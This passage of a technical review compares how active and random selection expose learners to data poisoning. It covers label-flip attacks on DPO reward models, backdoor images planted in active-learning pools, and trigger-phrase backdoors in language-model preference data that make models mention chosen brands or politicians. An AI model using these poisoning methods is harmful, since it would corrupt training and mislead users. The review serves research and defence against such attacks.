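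The calculation holds the set of pairs fixed, but a flip also changes which pairs the algorithm requests after retraining. In the example, this does little harm to the learner that requests ties. If flipped labels have turned its estimate by 0.1 radians (about 6°), the pairs it now predicts are ties have a true gap of about 0.3, and honest judges pick the better response 57% of the time. Those answers correct the estimate. The learner that requests wide gaps gets pairs close to its mistaken reward vector, and honest answers there correct the mistake much more slowly.

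For a general policy, such as a neural network, a flip in DPO still shifts the gradient by β times the gradient of the pair's log-probability margin. But as Yang and colleagues point out, this shift depends on the parameters and changes during training, so an attacker can no longer add up the flips' effects in advance. A neural network also has far more parameters than the developer has labels, so H has directions with no curvature. The formula cannot determine how the weights change along those directions. That change depends on the starting weights, the learning rate and the stopping time.

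Regularization with a quadratic penalty of strength λ adds λ to the curvature in every direction. With 100 labels and λ = 10, the curvature across the reward vector is 18.4 under random selection and 35 on ties, so a flip on ties has 53% as much effect as one under random selection, compared with 34% without the penalty. A strong penalty makes the selection rule matter less, but it also pulls the model away from the clean solution. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* gives bounds for both effects.

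The same paper proposes a defence that would conflict with some active rules. It scores each pair by β times the length of z, which a developer can compute without trusting the label, and removes the K highest-scoring pairs, where K is the largest number of flips the developer expects. A rule that favours large differences between responses would tend to select those same pairs, so trimming would discard the labels the developer chose most deliberately.

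*Misspecification.* The factor p(1 − p) comes from the model's predictions. If people judge by something the features leave out, a pair the model predicts to be a tie may have an obvious winner. The curvature formula still describes how the fit responds to a flip. But the two selection rules will then converge to different wrong models even without an attacker, and the linear example cannot show which of them is easier to exploit.

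### Guarantees for active learners under attack

First-order formulas describe an ordinary learner that treats every label as correct, while formal results on adversarial labels mostly concern learners designed to withstand them. In *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) study classifiers that attach a robustness level η to each prediction. The prediction must be correct as long as the attacker has corrupted at most a fraction η of the data, even if every corruption was aimed at that one test case.

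Their active learner goes through a pool of m examples in order. It keeps every classifier that has made at most ηm mistakes on the labels requested so far, and requests the next label only if the remaining classifiers disagree about it. The attacker knows which labels the learner will request and can corrupt all of the first ηm. With a pool of 10,000 and η = 1%, the first 100 labels could all be false. If the learner stopped after 1,000 labels, 10% of its training data would be corrupted, compared with an average of 1% for a random sample of the same pool. The exposure ratio is therefore 10.

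Balcan and colleagues conclude that large label savings are possible only when η is small. Their learner needs about c(ηm + d) labels, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d measures the complexity of the class of classifiers and c, the disagreement coefficient, measures how quickly the region of disagreement shrinks as the classifiers approach the truth. If c is 5 and the pool is large, the learner needs labels for about 5% of the pool at 1% corruption and for all of it at 20%.

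With these extra labels, the active learner stays reliable under attack and can guarantee as many predictions as one that labels the whole pool. For linear classifiers on data spread evenly over a nine-dimensional ball, with 1% corruption and a large enough pool, it can guarantee more than 80% of predictions. A second theorem covers an attacker who corrupts the pool in advance but cannot predict the learner's random draws. In that case, the number of labels grows with (1 + η/ε)², where ε is the extra error that the learner tolerates. Cutting ε from η to a tenth of η raises this factor from 4 to 121.

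These theorems have little bearing on the acquisition functions used for preferences, because none of those functions sets aside an allowance of ηm mistakes. The theorems also assume that some classifier in the class fits every honest label. Preference labels violate this assumption because, under the Bradley-Terry model, an honest judge often picks the worse response. Balcan and colleagues extend their approach to classes where no classifier fits every honest label, but with a weaker guarantee.

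Dueling bandits are closer to preference learning. In each round, the learner picks two options, sees which one wins, and incurs a regret equal to the average gap between the best option and the two it picked. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (Oh, 2026) compares the known bounds for linear rewards. Total regret after T rounds is of order d√T without corruption and d√T + dC with C flipped labels. Di and colleagues' algorithm already achieves the bound with corruption, and Oh proves that no algorithm can avoid regret of order dC.

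So each flip adds a fixed amount of regret, however long training runs. Ignoring constants, the attack adds more regret than ordinary learning once C exceeds √T, which after 10,000 rounds is 100 flips, or 1% of the labels. The algorithms achieve this bound by giving less weight to observations with high uncertainty. In linear bandits, the usual measure of uncertainty about a pair is the square root of its leverage, so the algorithms discount the same labels that leverage selection favors. Delays make this worse because, as Oh notes, each label has disproportionately high leverage when the learner has received little feedback.

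Regret cannot be used to calculate an amplification factor, though, because it measures the quality of the options shown during learning. A learner that picks pairs at random keeps showing poor options, so its regret grows in proportion to T whether or not any labels are poisoned. Regret would therefore favour the active learner even if its final model were easier to poison. For fixed datasets, the theory depends on which comparisons the data cover, and *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal et al., 2025) offers different methods for different assumptions about coverage.

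In *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) attack a learner that chooses its own queries. The learner keeps a set of reward functions that fit the answers so far. When the reinforcement learning algorithm needs the reward of a new trajectory (a sequence of states and actions), the learner asks people about it only if these functions disagree on the reward by more than a tolerance. It has people compare the trajectory with a fixed reference several times, then stores the estimated reward, shrinks the set, and never asks about that trajectory again.

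The attacker intercepts the answers and wants the learner to adopt a chosen target policy. The attacker passes on the honest answers for trajectories that the target policy would produce, and replaces the rest with answers drawn as if those trajectories had zero reward. If the target policy would not produce the reference trajectory, the proof requires that trajectory's true reward to be zero, which makes the false answers coin tosses. Three theorems show that the target policy is optimal under the false rewards, that the learner finds a nearly optimal policy for those rewards with high probability, and that this policy is close to the target.

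The attacker in these theorems can change every answer, so the theorems show that disagreement-based selection does not protect against someone with full control of the feedback. A random learner under the same control would presumably fail too. The two would differ in how many answers the attacker has to change, but the theorems do not include a random learner for comparison. Two features of the active learner should keep that number small. The number of comparisons does not grow with the number of trajectories that the reinforcement learning algorithm needs, and the learner never asks again about a false reward it has stored. Yang, Lyu and colleagues propose a defence that raises the learner's reward estimates by an amount that depends on the attacker's assumed budget, so the learner explores options that false answers would otherwise have led it to abandon.

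## Attacks on classifiers that choose their own training examples

A few researchers have run the same attack against an active learner and a learner that picks its examples at random, but only with classifiers. In most of these experiments, the attacker plants items in the unlabelled pool and honest annotators label them correctly. The results are therefore better evidence about exposure (how many bad items get into training) than about the effect of a false answer.

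### A backdoor tested against three uncertainty scores

Zhi and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison. Their attacker wants the classifier to put any image with a hidden pattern into a class of the attacker's choice. The classifier is already well trained but has to adapt to a pool of unfamiliar images, which the experimenters made by corrupting test images until it got every one wrong. In each of ten rounds, it gets labels for another 1% of the pool and continues training.

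Zhi and colleagues ran experiments on Fashion-MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) and SVHN (house numbers). They compared random selection with three uncertainty scores: entropy, margin (which selects images whose top two classes are nearly tied) and least confidence (which selects images whose top class has a low probability). The attacker plants 0.5% or 1% of the pool, using either SIG, a faint wave across the whole image, or CL, a small patch. They ran each process with three random seeds and averaged the results over all ten possible target classes.

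This attacker is strong because it knows the model's exact architecture and weights before the learner selects anything, and it uses them to make the model more uncertain about the planted images. The random arm is given the same planted images.

### Ten times the exposure, less than three times the success

The pool contains one version of each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. At a 0.5% poisoning rate, the attacker plants 50 images, and the learner requests about 1,000 labels. With the SIG pattern, before optimization against the selector, entropy selection picked 29.1% of the planted images and random selection picked 7.6%. The attack succeeded 29.7% of the time under entropy selection and 14.6% under random selection. After 15 rounds of optimization, entropy selection picked 89.4% of the planted images and random selection picked 8.6%, with attack success rates of 43.7% and 16.4%. Entropy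 selection then picked 10.4 times as many planted images as random selection, and the attack succeeded 2.7 times as often.

Sorting all the arms of this experiment by exposure shows how closely success follows it:

| Selection rule | Planted images | Share selected | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Before optimization | 7.6% | 14.6% |
| Random | After 15 rounds | 8.6% | 16.4% |
| Margin | Before optimization | 14.6% | 21.0% |
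| Least confidence | Before optimization | 28.5% | 27.1% |
| Entropy | Before optimization | 29.1% | 29.7% |
| Margin | After 15 rounds | 35.5% | 30.0% |
| Entropy | After 15 rounds | 89.4% | 43.7% |
| Least confidence | After 15 rounds | 95.8% | 48.2% |

Attack success rises with each row down the table, regardless of the selection rule. If active selection also made each planted image more harmful, attacks in the active arms should succeed more often than their exposure predicts, but there is little sign of that.

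The ratio of 2.7 compares raw success rates because Zhi and colleagues give no rate for a model trained without planted images. Their random arm allows a rough estimate of that rate. After one round, random selection had picked on average less than one of the 50 planted images, and the success rate was 11.5% in one set of runs and 10.7% in another. (The appendix table with these figures seems to have its row labels reversed, judging by the paper's other tables.) If a clean model would score about the same in both arms, excess harm is about 32 or 33 points under entropy selection and 5 or 6 under random selection, which makes the amplification factor about 6.

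The active arm had 6 times the harm with 10.4 times the exposure, so each selected image did about 60% as much harm. Diminishing returns could explain this even if active selection did not weaken the images. In the table, the first 15 planted images added more harm than the next 30, so an arm with 45 of them will have a lower average per image.

Exposure to planted images does not by itself predict how much an attacker gains. With the SIG pattern and 1% of the pool planted, entropy selection picked 7.8 or 7.9 times as many planted images as random selection on all three datasets. The attack's success rate under entropy selection was 2.4 times the rate under random selection on CIFAR-10, 1.6 times on Fashion-MNIST and 1.1 times on SVHN. On SVHN the attack succeeded 94.0% of the time under entropy selection, close to the highest rate in the paper, but it also succeeded 84.4% of the time under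 random selection. A handful of planted images was nearly enough to reach the higher rate, so the extra ones added little.

Entropy selection didn't reliably improve accuracy. In the 0.5% experiments with the SIG pattern, after 15 rounds of optimization, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from the unfamiliar pool was 55.2% under entropy selection and 57.8% under random selection. On Fashion-MNIST, it was 52.5% under entropy selection and 50.1% under random selection.

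### Forcing every planted image into training

To estimate an upper bound on the attack's success, Zhi and colleagues also forced the learner to take every planted image in the first round. On CIFAR-10, with SIG and 0.5% planted, the attack then succeeded 46.0% of the time. Entropy selection reached 43.7% with nine tenths of the planted images, so getting more of them past the selector would have helped the attacker little. This supports the exposure explanation. The estimated bound is not strict, since least-confidence selection slightly exceeded it, at 48.2%.

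The control leaves several things unmatched. Zhi and colleagues do not say how the learner chose the rest of its labels in the forced run. If it chose them at random, the similar success rates suggest that the other images in the training set matter little. If it chose them by uncertainty, both runs used active selection, and the comparison cannot isolate its effect on potency, the harm done by each bad item. The forced run also included all the planted images at the start, whereas a random learner would collect them gradually over ten rounds.

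The planted images may also differ between the control and the attack. The paper gives the same forced-inclusion rate for every amount of optimization, which suggests that the control ran once, with one set of images. A difference in the images could explain a result that exposure does not. With the CL pattern on CIFAR-10 at 0.5%, entropy selection took in 81.0% of the optimized images, but the attack succeeded only 25.0% of the time, compared with 55.1% when all the planted images were forced in. Altering an image to make the model uncertain may have made the CL pattern harder to learn. The uncertain honest images chosen alongside the planted ones may also have counteracted them.

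A cleaner control would give a random learner the same 45 optimized images in the same rounds as the entropy learner, and have it choose its other training images at random. Any remaining difference in attack success would then come from the other images the two learners chose.

### What the attacker has to know

The advantage over random selection disappeared when the attacker did not have the exact model. When Zhi and colleagues optimized the planted images against a model with a different architecture or different random starting weights, both the share selected and the attack success rate fell to about the level of random selection, even with standard techniques for making attacks transfer between models. They attribute this to models with similar accuracy often being uncertain about different images. They do not give figures for these tests, but the results imply an amplification factor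 close to 1.

Retraining appears to have a similar effect. Entropy selection picked 89.4% of the optimized images in the first round and none of the rest in the next nine, as the model was updated. Random selection had picked 0.8% of the planted images after the first round and 8.6% after the tenth. An attacker who optimizes the images once, against a single version of the model, has only one good chance to get them selected.

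Access to the model's answers can substitute for access to its weights. The attacker in *Double-Cross Attacks* (Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher, 2021) did not know the classifier's architecture or weights, and could only send it images and see its confidence scores or just its predicted label. The attacker sent up to about 520,000 images, a large number but possible against a public service. The classifier requested a label whenever the margin between its top two classes fell below a threshold. On the ImageNet photo dataset, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with planted images making up less than 0.1% of the training data. When the attacker saw only predicted labels, the average success rate was 68% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on SVHN.

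Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also tested the attack on their own model in Amazon's SageMaker labelling service, with paid workers as annotators. All the planted images passed the service's default selection rule. The workers gave 98.1% of them the correct label, which was the one the attacker wanted, compared with 99.1% of clean images. These experiments show that the attack works against a real active learning service, but they give no amplification factor because they had no matching comparison arm with random selection.

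They also point out that a filter for unusual images would discard the images an active learner is trying to collect, much as trimming can do in preference data.

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning* (2021) examines learners that combine active selection with transfer learning, which reuses a model trained for another task. *Robust Active Learning* (2021) found that random selection gave more robust classifiers than ten other acquisition functions, but its attacks alter the inputs to a trained model, not the training data. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) found that active selection beat random selection by about 3 to 8 percentage points in language-model backdoors, but there the attacker uses the active learner to choose poisoned data.

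### Mixing selection rules as a defence

Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning*, tested whether a learner can protect itself by not always asking for labels on the examples it finds most uncertain. In a 2014 study by Brad Miller and others, an attacker had placed examples close to the classifier's decision boundary. Miller, Hu and colleagues argued that this attack depended on annotators mislabelling those examples, and set out to show that an attacker could do damage even when every label was correct.

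The learner was a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a straight boundary. It began with ten labelled examples and a pool of 190, and requested one label at a time. The attacker knew the current boundary and all the data. Before each request, the attacker added one example lying exactly on the boundary, choosing the available candidate expected to improve the classifier least. The experiment ran on artificial two-dimensional data and on handwritten fives and sixes, with ten trials on each.

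On the artificial data, uncertainty sampling lost accuracy over roughly the first 15 queries and then recovered. Once the boundary was nearly right, more examples on it could even help. On the digits the delay was much longer, and uncertainty sampling was the best strategy without an attack and the worst with one. Random selection resisted the attack on both datasets, but it ended up less accurate than the mixed strategies on the artificial data and did poorly on the digits when there was no attack.

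The number of planted examples each learner requested explains much of this. Uncertainty sampling requested the attacker's planted example at all 15 queries. The random learner's pool contained one planted example at the first query and about 15 out of 191 at the fifteenth, so on average it would have requested fewer than one in 15 queries.

On each query, the mixed strategies had probability p of choosing the example with the highest expected improvement to the classifier, and otherwise chose the most uncertain one. Under attack, accuracy improved as p rose from 0.25 to 0.75, but without an attack p made little difference. Always choosing by expected improvement worked well early on, but it drew too many examples from one class and settled on a worse boundary.

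This is only limited encouragement for defenders, because the attacker in these trials picked examples with the lowest expected improvement, and a rule that selects the highest was bound to avoid them. An attacker who knew about the mixture could plant examples that score well on both criteria. Zhi and colleagues also suggest defending by randomizing or combining acquisition functions, but they did not test this.

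Miller and colleagues plot their error rates as curves without stating the values, so their results show the direction and rough duration of the effect but give no amplification factor. They expected mislabelling, the case closest to a dishonest preference judge, to make the damage last, but they kept the labels honest throughout.

### When the attacker changes the labels

Mendez's master's thesis, *Backdoor Attacks in Active Learning* (2025), comes closer to that case. Her learner always requests labels for the images it is least sure of. After each round of selection, the attacker adds a trigger to 1% or 5% of the chosen images and changes their labels to the target class. This fixes the number of poisoned images, and the experiment varies whether the attacker poisons the most uncertain of the selected images, the most confident or a random subset.

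On CIFAR-10, poisoning the most uncertain images was the least effective choice. Against a ResNet, a deep image classifier, the attack succeeded less than about 10% of the time with those images and about 90% of the time with the images the model classified most confidently. A plausible reason is that a model can fit a wrong label on an ambiguous image by shifting its decision boundary slightly, but can fit one on a clear image only by learning the trigger. On the simpler MNIST digits, a small network fully learned the backdoor within four rounds even from uncertain images, so the disadvantage depends on the task and the model.

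This counts against the idea that the examples most informative to the learner are also the most useful to an attacker. But the thesis has no arm that requests images at random, so it does not test active against random selection. All of the poisoned images came from batches the learner chose because it was uncertain about the images in them, and a random batch would have contained more images that were easy for the model. If poisoning easy images does more harm, a learner that selects at random could be more vulnerable to an attacker who changes labels after selection.

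Mendez also compared poisoning the selected images with poisoning the pool before selection. Poisoning after selection consistently succeeded more often, because the learner could no longer skip a poisoned image. A dishonest annotator always has this advantage. But when the attacker had to keep the labels correct, success depended heavily on how many images of the target class the learner requested.

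One defence study that Mendez reviews compared an active method with random selection under malicious mislabelling. Accuracy on a two-class task averaged 89% with the active method and about 50% with random selection, which is what guessing would give. The active method also included adversarial training, which exposes the model to deliberately altered inputs as it learns, so the gap cannot be attributed to the choice of examples alone.

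## Experiments with honest labelling errors

Mendez tested an attacker who changed labels, but she did not include a learner that picked images at random. Other experiments include one, but their wrong labels are accidental, like those of a tired or confused annotator. These experiments can show whether an active learner collects more wrong labels than a random one, and whether each wrong label does more harm to the active learner.

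### Two kinds of error on three datasets

Uy tested both possibilities on three public datasets, each with two classes: 569 breast tumours, 1,372 banknotes and 19,020 recordings from a gamma-ray telescope. The learner was logistic regression, the same kind of model as the linear reward model above, but applied to single examples. It started with 20 correct labels and requested five more at a time until it had 120. Uncertainty sampling chose the examples whose predicted probability was closest to 50%, and random selection drew from the same pool. Uy repeated this 100 times per dataset with different random splits of the data. In each repetition, both rules had the same starting labels and the same mislabelled examples in the pool.

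Uniform errors gave every label outside the starting 20 the same chance of being wrong, from 2.5% to 30%. Hard-case errors had the same average rate, but harder examples were more likely to be mislabelled. Uy measured difficulty by training a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) on correct labels and counting an example as hard if the forest's prediction for it was close to 50%. The forest never trained on the examples it scored, and the learner had no access to the scores. If the average difficulty were 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the average error rate 10%, the easiest examples would have a 2% chance of a wrong label and the hardest 41.5%.

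The main outcome was balanced accuracy, averaged over the learning curve from 20 to 120 labels. With correct labels, uncertainty sampling beat random selection on every dataset, by 1.09 to 1.77 percentage points. Errors can shrink this lead. The reduction equals the accuracy lost to errors in the active arm minus the accuracy lost in the random arm. For example, if errors lower the active learner's accuracy by three points and the random learner's by two, the lead falls by one point.

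On the breast tumours, hard-case errors left a smaller lead than uniform errors. The difference was 0.84 to 1.26 points at the six error rates from 2.5% to 20%, and it remained significant after correction for the number of tests. On the banknotes and the telescope data, no difference was significant after the correction at any error rate.

The active learner's average lead over the random learner never fell below zero on any dataset, for either kind of error, even at a 30% error rate. This limits how much more the errors can have hurt the active learner. On the breast tumours, they lowered its score by at most 1.77 points more than the random learner's. The paper reports only the differences between the two learners, not each one's own loss, so an amplification factor cannot be calculated. An average over the curve can also hide a reversal late in training. With 30% hard-case errors on the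 breast tumours, uncertainty sampling ended 0.24 points behind, although the uncertainty interval ran from 1.33 points behind to 0.91 ahead.

### The exposure-matched control

If hard cases attract errors and an active learner asks about hard cases, it will buy more wrong labels. Errors on hard cases might also do more damage than the same number of errors elsewhere. Uy separated these effects by adding runs with matched exposure, in the following steps:

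1. Run uncertainty sampling with hard-case errors 100 times at a given error rate, and record the share of wrong labels each run has collected by the end.
2. For each run, take the average of that share over the other 99 runs. Leaving the run out stops its own luck from setting its target.
3. Run uncertainty sampling again with uniform errors, using the average from step 2 as the error rate.
4. Compare the balanced accuracy of the two sets of runs at 120 labels.

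Suppose the error rate in the pool is 10%, but uncertainty sampling ends up with 18% wrong labels because it prefers hard cases. The control then applies an 18% error rate to all cases, easy or hard. Both sets of runs finish with about the same share of wrong labels, but only the first has them concentrated on hard cases. In the experiment, the average shares of wrong labels in the two sets agreed to within one percentage point at every error rate.

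Uy had predicted that the concentrated errors would be more harmful. No result in that direction remained significant after correction, and two results on the telescope data were in the opposite direction.

| Dataset | Lead of uncertainty sampling with correct labels | Lead with hard-case errors, compared with uniform errors | Accuracy with hard-case errors, compared with uniform errors at matched exposure |
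|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | 1.77 points | 0.84 to 1.26 points smaller at six of eight rates | No significant difference |
| Banknotes | 1.45 points | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Telescope recordings | 1.09 points | No significant difference | 1.38 points higher at a 10% error rate, 1.89 points higher at 15% |

The results on the telescope data resemble Mendez's finding that wrong labels on uncertain images did the least damage, but Uy could not identify the cause. The nonsignificant results also do not prove that the location of errors is irrelevant. On the breast tumour data, the estimates at the two lowest error rates suggested extra harm before the correction.

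This control is a narrower comparison than the potency ratio, because both sets of runs use uncertainty sampling and differ in where the errors are placed. The potency ratio compares uncertainty sampling with random selection at equal exposure. The main experiment with uniform errors is closer to that comparison, because a uniform error rate gives both rules the same expected number of wrong labels. Uncertainty sampling also outperformed random selection on average in that experiment, so if each wrong label did hurt it more, the extra harm was smaller than the benefit of choosing its own examples.

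Like the forced-inclusion test on planted images, the control matches the final exposure but not when each bad label arrived. The 20 starting labels, a sixth of the final training set, were also always correct. This protected the first rounds, when a single wrong label can change a model most.

One independent researcher did the study, and fixed the analysis plan before looking at the results but did not register it publicly. The study covers one simple model on data with 4 to 30 features. The errors come from a formula, and the hard cases were identified using a random forest, so they may not be the ones that confuse people.

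In one other study, honest errors did cancel the advantage of active selection. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* found that entropy sampling did worse than random sampling when labellers were assigned to examples at random, and attributed this to entropy sampling picking examples that are harder to label correctly. BADGE, which combines uncertainty with variety, was competitive on some datasets under the milder of two noise models but collapsed on most datasets under the harsher one. The paper's own method chooses examples and labellers together, which lets a developer send difficult examples to reliable labellers.

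### Mistaken teachers in simulated robot control

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tests the effect of honest errors on preference learning in simulated robot control, using a program called a teacher in place of the human judge. The teacher compares two short segments of a robot's movement and prefers the one with the higher true reward, which the learner cannot see. The Oracle teacher always answers correctly, while the Mistake teacher gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. (An appendix lists the Mistake teacher's error rate as 0, presumably a misprint, since that would make it identical to the Oracle.) The other teachers have different flaws, such as giving too much weight to the end of a segment or skipping comparisons between two bad ones.

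Lee and colleagues compared several sampling rules on Quadruped, a task in which a four-legged robot learns to walk. They call random selection uniform sampling, while disagreement and entropy sampling use the ensemble-disagreement and predictive-entropy scores. They used the learning algorithm from *PEBBLE* (2021), which lets the robot explore before the teacher answers any questions and updates the rewards of all past experience whenever the reward model changes. They tested budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 questions, with ten runs per condition.

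The Mistake teacher is the right choice for measuring potency because it errs at the same rate whatever the question. With 2,000 questions, each sampling rule therefore collects about 200 wrong answers. Excess harm here is the robot's return with the Oracle minus its return with the Mistake teacher.

The paper shows the Quadruped returns only in charts, so the amplification factor cannot be calculated from its text. Lee and colleagues state that disagreement and entropy sampling did better than the other rules on Quadruped, and that rules aiming to cover a wide variety of pairs did no better than uniform sampling.

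A ranking like this cannot replace the missing figures. As an invented example, suppose disagreement sampling reaches 80% of the best possible return with the Oracle and 60% with the Mistake teacher, while uniform sampling reaches 60% and 50%. Disagreement sampling is better with both teachers, but the errors lower its return by 20 points and that of uniform sampling by only 10, so the amplification factor is 2. If disagreement sampling had reached 75% with the Mistake teacher, the ranking would be the same but the factor would be 0.5.

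A result with another teacher suggests one way active selection could limit the harm from random errors. The Equal teacher labels two segments equally good if their rewards are close. Disagreement and entropy sampling received more of these "equal" labels than the other selection rules and still produced better robots. These two rules therefore chose more pairs with similar rewards, and a wrong label on such a pair misstates the true reward only slightly.

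The benchmark's two learning algorithms often performed poorly with teachers that could give wrong labels, and *RIME* (2024), which develops a more robust learner, describes the Mistake teacher as significantly detrimental across various environments. Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which replaces a label of 1 with 0.95 and a label of 0 with 0.05. This is equivalent to assuming, as Christiano and colleagues did, that judges answer at random 10% of the time. Label smoothing helped only marginally on a walking task with the Mistake teacher.

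### What later work found about sampling rules

Quadruped is a favourable case for active selection. *PEBBLE* found the same advantage there but no extra gain on the simpler Walker and Cheetah tasks. In its robot-arm experiments, uncertainty-based rules generally did better, except on easy tasks such as closing a drawer, where the sampling rule made little difference. Those runs used a teacher that made no mistakes.

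Shin and colleagues also used correct answers, with recorded behaviour instead of live robots. Averaged over three runs, ensemble disagreement beat random selection on 14 of 16 tasks. When they estimated disagreement with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a single network, active selection did worse than random selection on 11 of the 16. The acquisition function stayed the same, and only the uncertainty estimate changed.

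Their experiments also show a problem with testing poisoning on such tasks. On 11 of the 16, a robot trained with a reward of zero everywhere, or with one constant reward, did nearly as well as one trained with the true reward. On one dataset for Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, the robot scored 1,193 with the constant reward and 1,152 with the true reward. The recorded behaviour largely determined the result, so corrupting the reward model would have had little visible effect under any selection rule, which an experimenter could easily mistake for robustness.

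More recent robot studies have mostly used a single sampling rule. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) varies the teachers but uses disagreement sampling in every experiment, because it reliably gave the best policies. The results therefore cannot show whether another rule would have been less affected by the errors.

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, uses uniform sampling by default. Its robots learn from several teachers who want different things, such as speed and low energy use. In a separate test on a simulated cheetah, an entropy rule that picked the most uncertain pairs of segments from a pool ten times larger than needed did consistently but only slightly better than uniform sampling. The length of the segments mattered more than which ones the teacher compared.

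Adikari and colleagues also flipped labels with a probability of up to 15%, and the robots still performed reasonably well. But they varied the errors and the sampling rule in separate experiments, so they did not measure whether errors do more harm under the entropy rule. Their learner chose its questions only from behaviour recorded before the first label, so wrong answers could not change which pairs were available.

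### Why random errors are a weak stand-in for malice

Random errors partly cancel, while an attacker's false labels can all push the same way. Suppose honest judges prefer response A to response B with probability p, and each label has a probability ε of being flipped by accident. A then wins with probability

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), which means p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

If 10% of labels are flipped at random, a response that would win 90% of comparisons with correct labels wins 82%, and a tie remains a tie. The response that honest judges prefer still wins more often as long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped, so a developer can compensate for random errors by collecting more labels. For pairs close to a tie, the number needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the error rate, so 2,000 labels with 10% errors are about as informative as 1,280 correct ones.

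If 10% of annotators instead always vote for the response that mentions a certain brand, and honest judges prefer that response with probability p, it wins with probability 0.9p + 0.1. A response that honest judges prefer 50% of the time then wins 55% of comparisons, and one they prefer only 46% of the time wins just over 51%. Buying more labels from the same annotators increases the model's confidence in the wrong answer.

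The push from k accidental flips typically grows with √k, while the push from k directed flips grows with k, so the difference widens as the number of flips increases. In the earlier example, a linear reward model with one feature for helpfulness and one for the brand is trained on 2,000 ties, of which 200 carry a flipped label. If the flips are accidental, about half push the brand weight up and half push it down. The typical imbalance is √200, or about 14 flips, which moves the brand weight by about 0.03. If an attacker makes all 200 flips in favour of the brand, the weight rises by 0.40.

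Accidental errors cancel only partially because those on pairs with a clear winner always favour the worse response. Across many pairs, these errors shorten the reward vector, so the model predicts a weaker preference for helpful responses. Their effects on the brand feature still cancel on average.

A selection rule can therefore do well with honest errors and still be easy for an attacker to exploit. In the worked example above, a learner that queries only pairs with wide gaps in helpfulness has very little curvature in the brand direction. Accidental errors would leave its judgement of helpfulness largely intact, and balanced accuracy or a robot's average return would probably show little damage. But an attacker promoting the brand could shift the learner in that direction with very little poisoning.

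Accidental errors also do not depend on which questions the learner asks. Uy chose which labels would be wrong before the learner selected anything, and the Mistake teacher errs at random. A dishonest annotator, however, can reserve false answers for the pairs that serve the attack.

When Adikari and colleagues trained a single reward model on the pooled labels of two teachers with conflicting aims, the robots made almost no progress, whereas randomly flipping 15% of the labels did limited damage. This gives a rough idea of what consistently opposed labels can do, but each teacher supplied half of the labels, a far larger share than most attackers could control.

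The exposure findings apply to malicious labels only if those labels follow the same pattern as honest errors. An annotator who lies on a fixed share of all questions does not follow that pattern, but a cautious attacker might, because a false answer to a close question is easy to mistake for an honest difference of opinion. An active learner that looks for close questions would then give this attacker more chances to lie unnoticed.

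## Poisoning experiments on fixed language-model preference data

Several teams have put false or doctored preferences into the training data of language models. None used an active learner, so their results cannot give an amplification factor. They show how harm grows with the number of corrupted labels when the attacked pairs are a random sample, which is roughly the curve that the random-selection arm of a comparison would follow. They also show whether flipping a carefully chosen pair does more damage than flipping an arbitrary one. If all pairs were equally harmful to flip, active selection would lose one of its main ways of amplifying poisoning.

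### How harm grows with the poisoned share

Fu and colleagues ran the widest set of tests. They used DPO to train 22 open-weight models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on preference data with 3% of the pairs poisoned. The attacker wanted the model to mention a chosen name or subject (Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration) whenever a prompt ended in a short trigger phrase. To make the poisoned pairs, a commercial language model rewrote the winning response to include the name or subject, and the label stayed the same. An annotator who can only choose between two given responses could not have produced these pairs.

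The same poisoning dose had very different effects across models. Averaged over the four targets, the attack raised the rate of mentions by 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5-9B and by 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14B. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less vulnerable in others. The target mattered as much as the model, with mentions in Llama-2-7B rising by 96 points for Trump and by 4 for Tesla. The trigger also mattered. When Fu and colleagues changed only the trigger phrase, the success rate of the Tesla attack on Llama-3-8B ranged from 5% to 97%. Phrases that clashed with the surrounding text tended to work best, and a selector that rewards novelty might also favour prompts containing them.

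Fu and colleagues varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5% for three of the models and two of the names, and fitted a line to the logarithm of mention frequency. Their separate results at 3% provide a check on the fits.

| Model and name | Growth in mentions per extra percentage point of poison | Excess mentions at 3%, from the fitted line | Excess mentions at 3%, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, Tesla | 2.6 times | 1.2 points | 1.3 points |
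| Phi-2, Trump | 1.8 times | 1.6 points | 1.3 points |
| Llama-3-8B, Tesla | 4.2 times | 4.4 points | 5.6 points |
| Llama-3-8B, Trump | 6.2 times | over 100 points | 86 points |
| Qwen-1.5-14B, Tesla | 4.7 times | 6.4 points | 65 points |
| Qwen-1.5-14B, Trump | 6.2 times | 70 points | 83 points |

Four of the six lines come reasonably close. The line for Llama-3-8B and Trump predicts an impossible frequency, so the real curve must flatten before that point. The line for Qwen-1.5-14B and Tesla is too low by a factor of ten. A log-linear relationship therefore describes the lower part of the curve fairly well but is a poor predictor of the harm at a particular dose.

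The steepness also differs between models. Tripling the poisoned share from 1% to 3% multiplies the excess harm by about 10 on the Phi-2 line for Tesla and by about 23 on the Llama-3-8B line. The same selector could therefore produce very different amplification factors in the two models through exposure alone.

Changing the training algorithm made less difference than changing the model. In a separate test on Llama-2-7B, the attacker tried to make answers to triggered prompts less helpful or more harmful. Average attack success was 30.0 points with DPO, 22.7 with IPO (a variant that reduces overfitting) and 28.6 with rDPO (a variant designed for noisy preference labels). The small improvement with rDPO fits the earlier point that protection against honest errors may not protect against directed ones.

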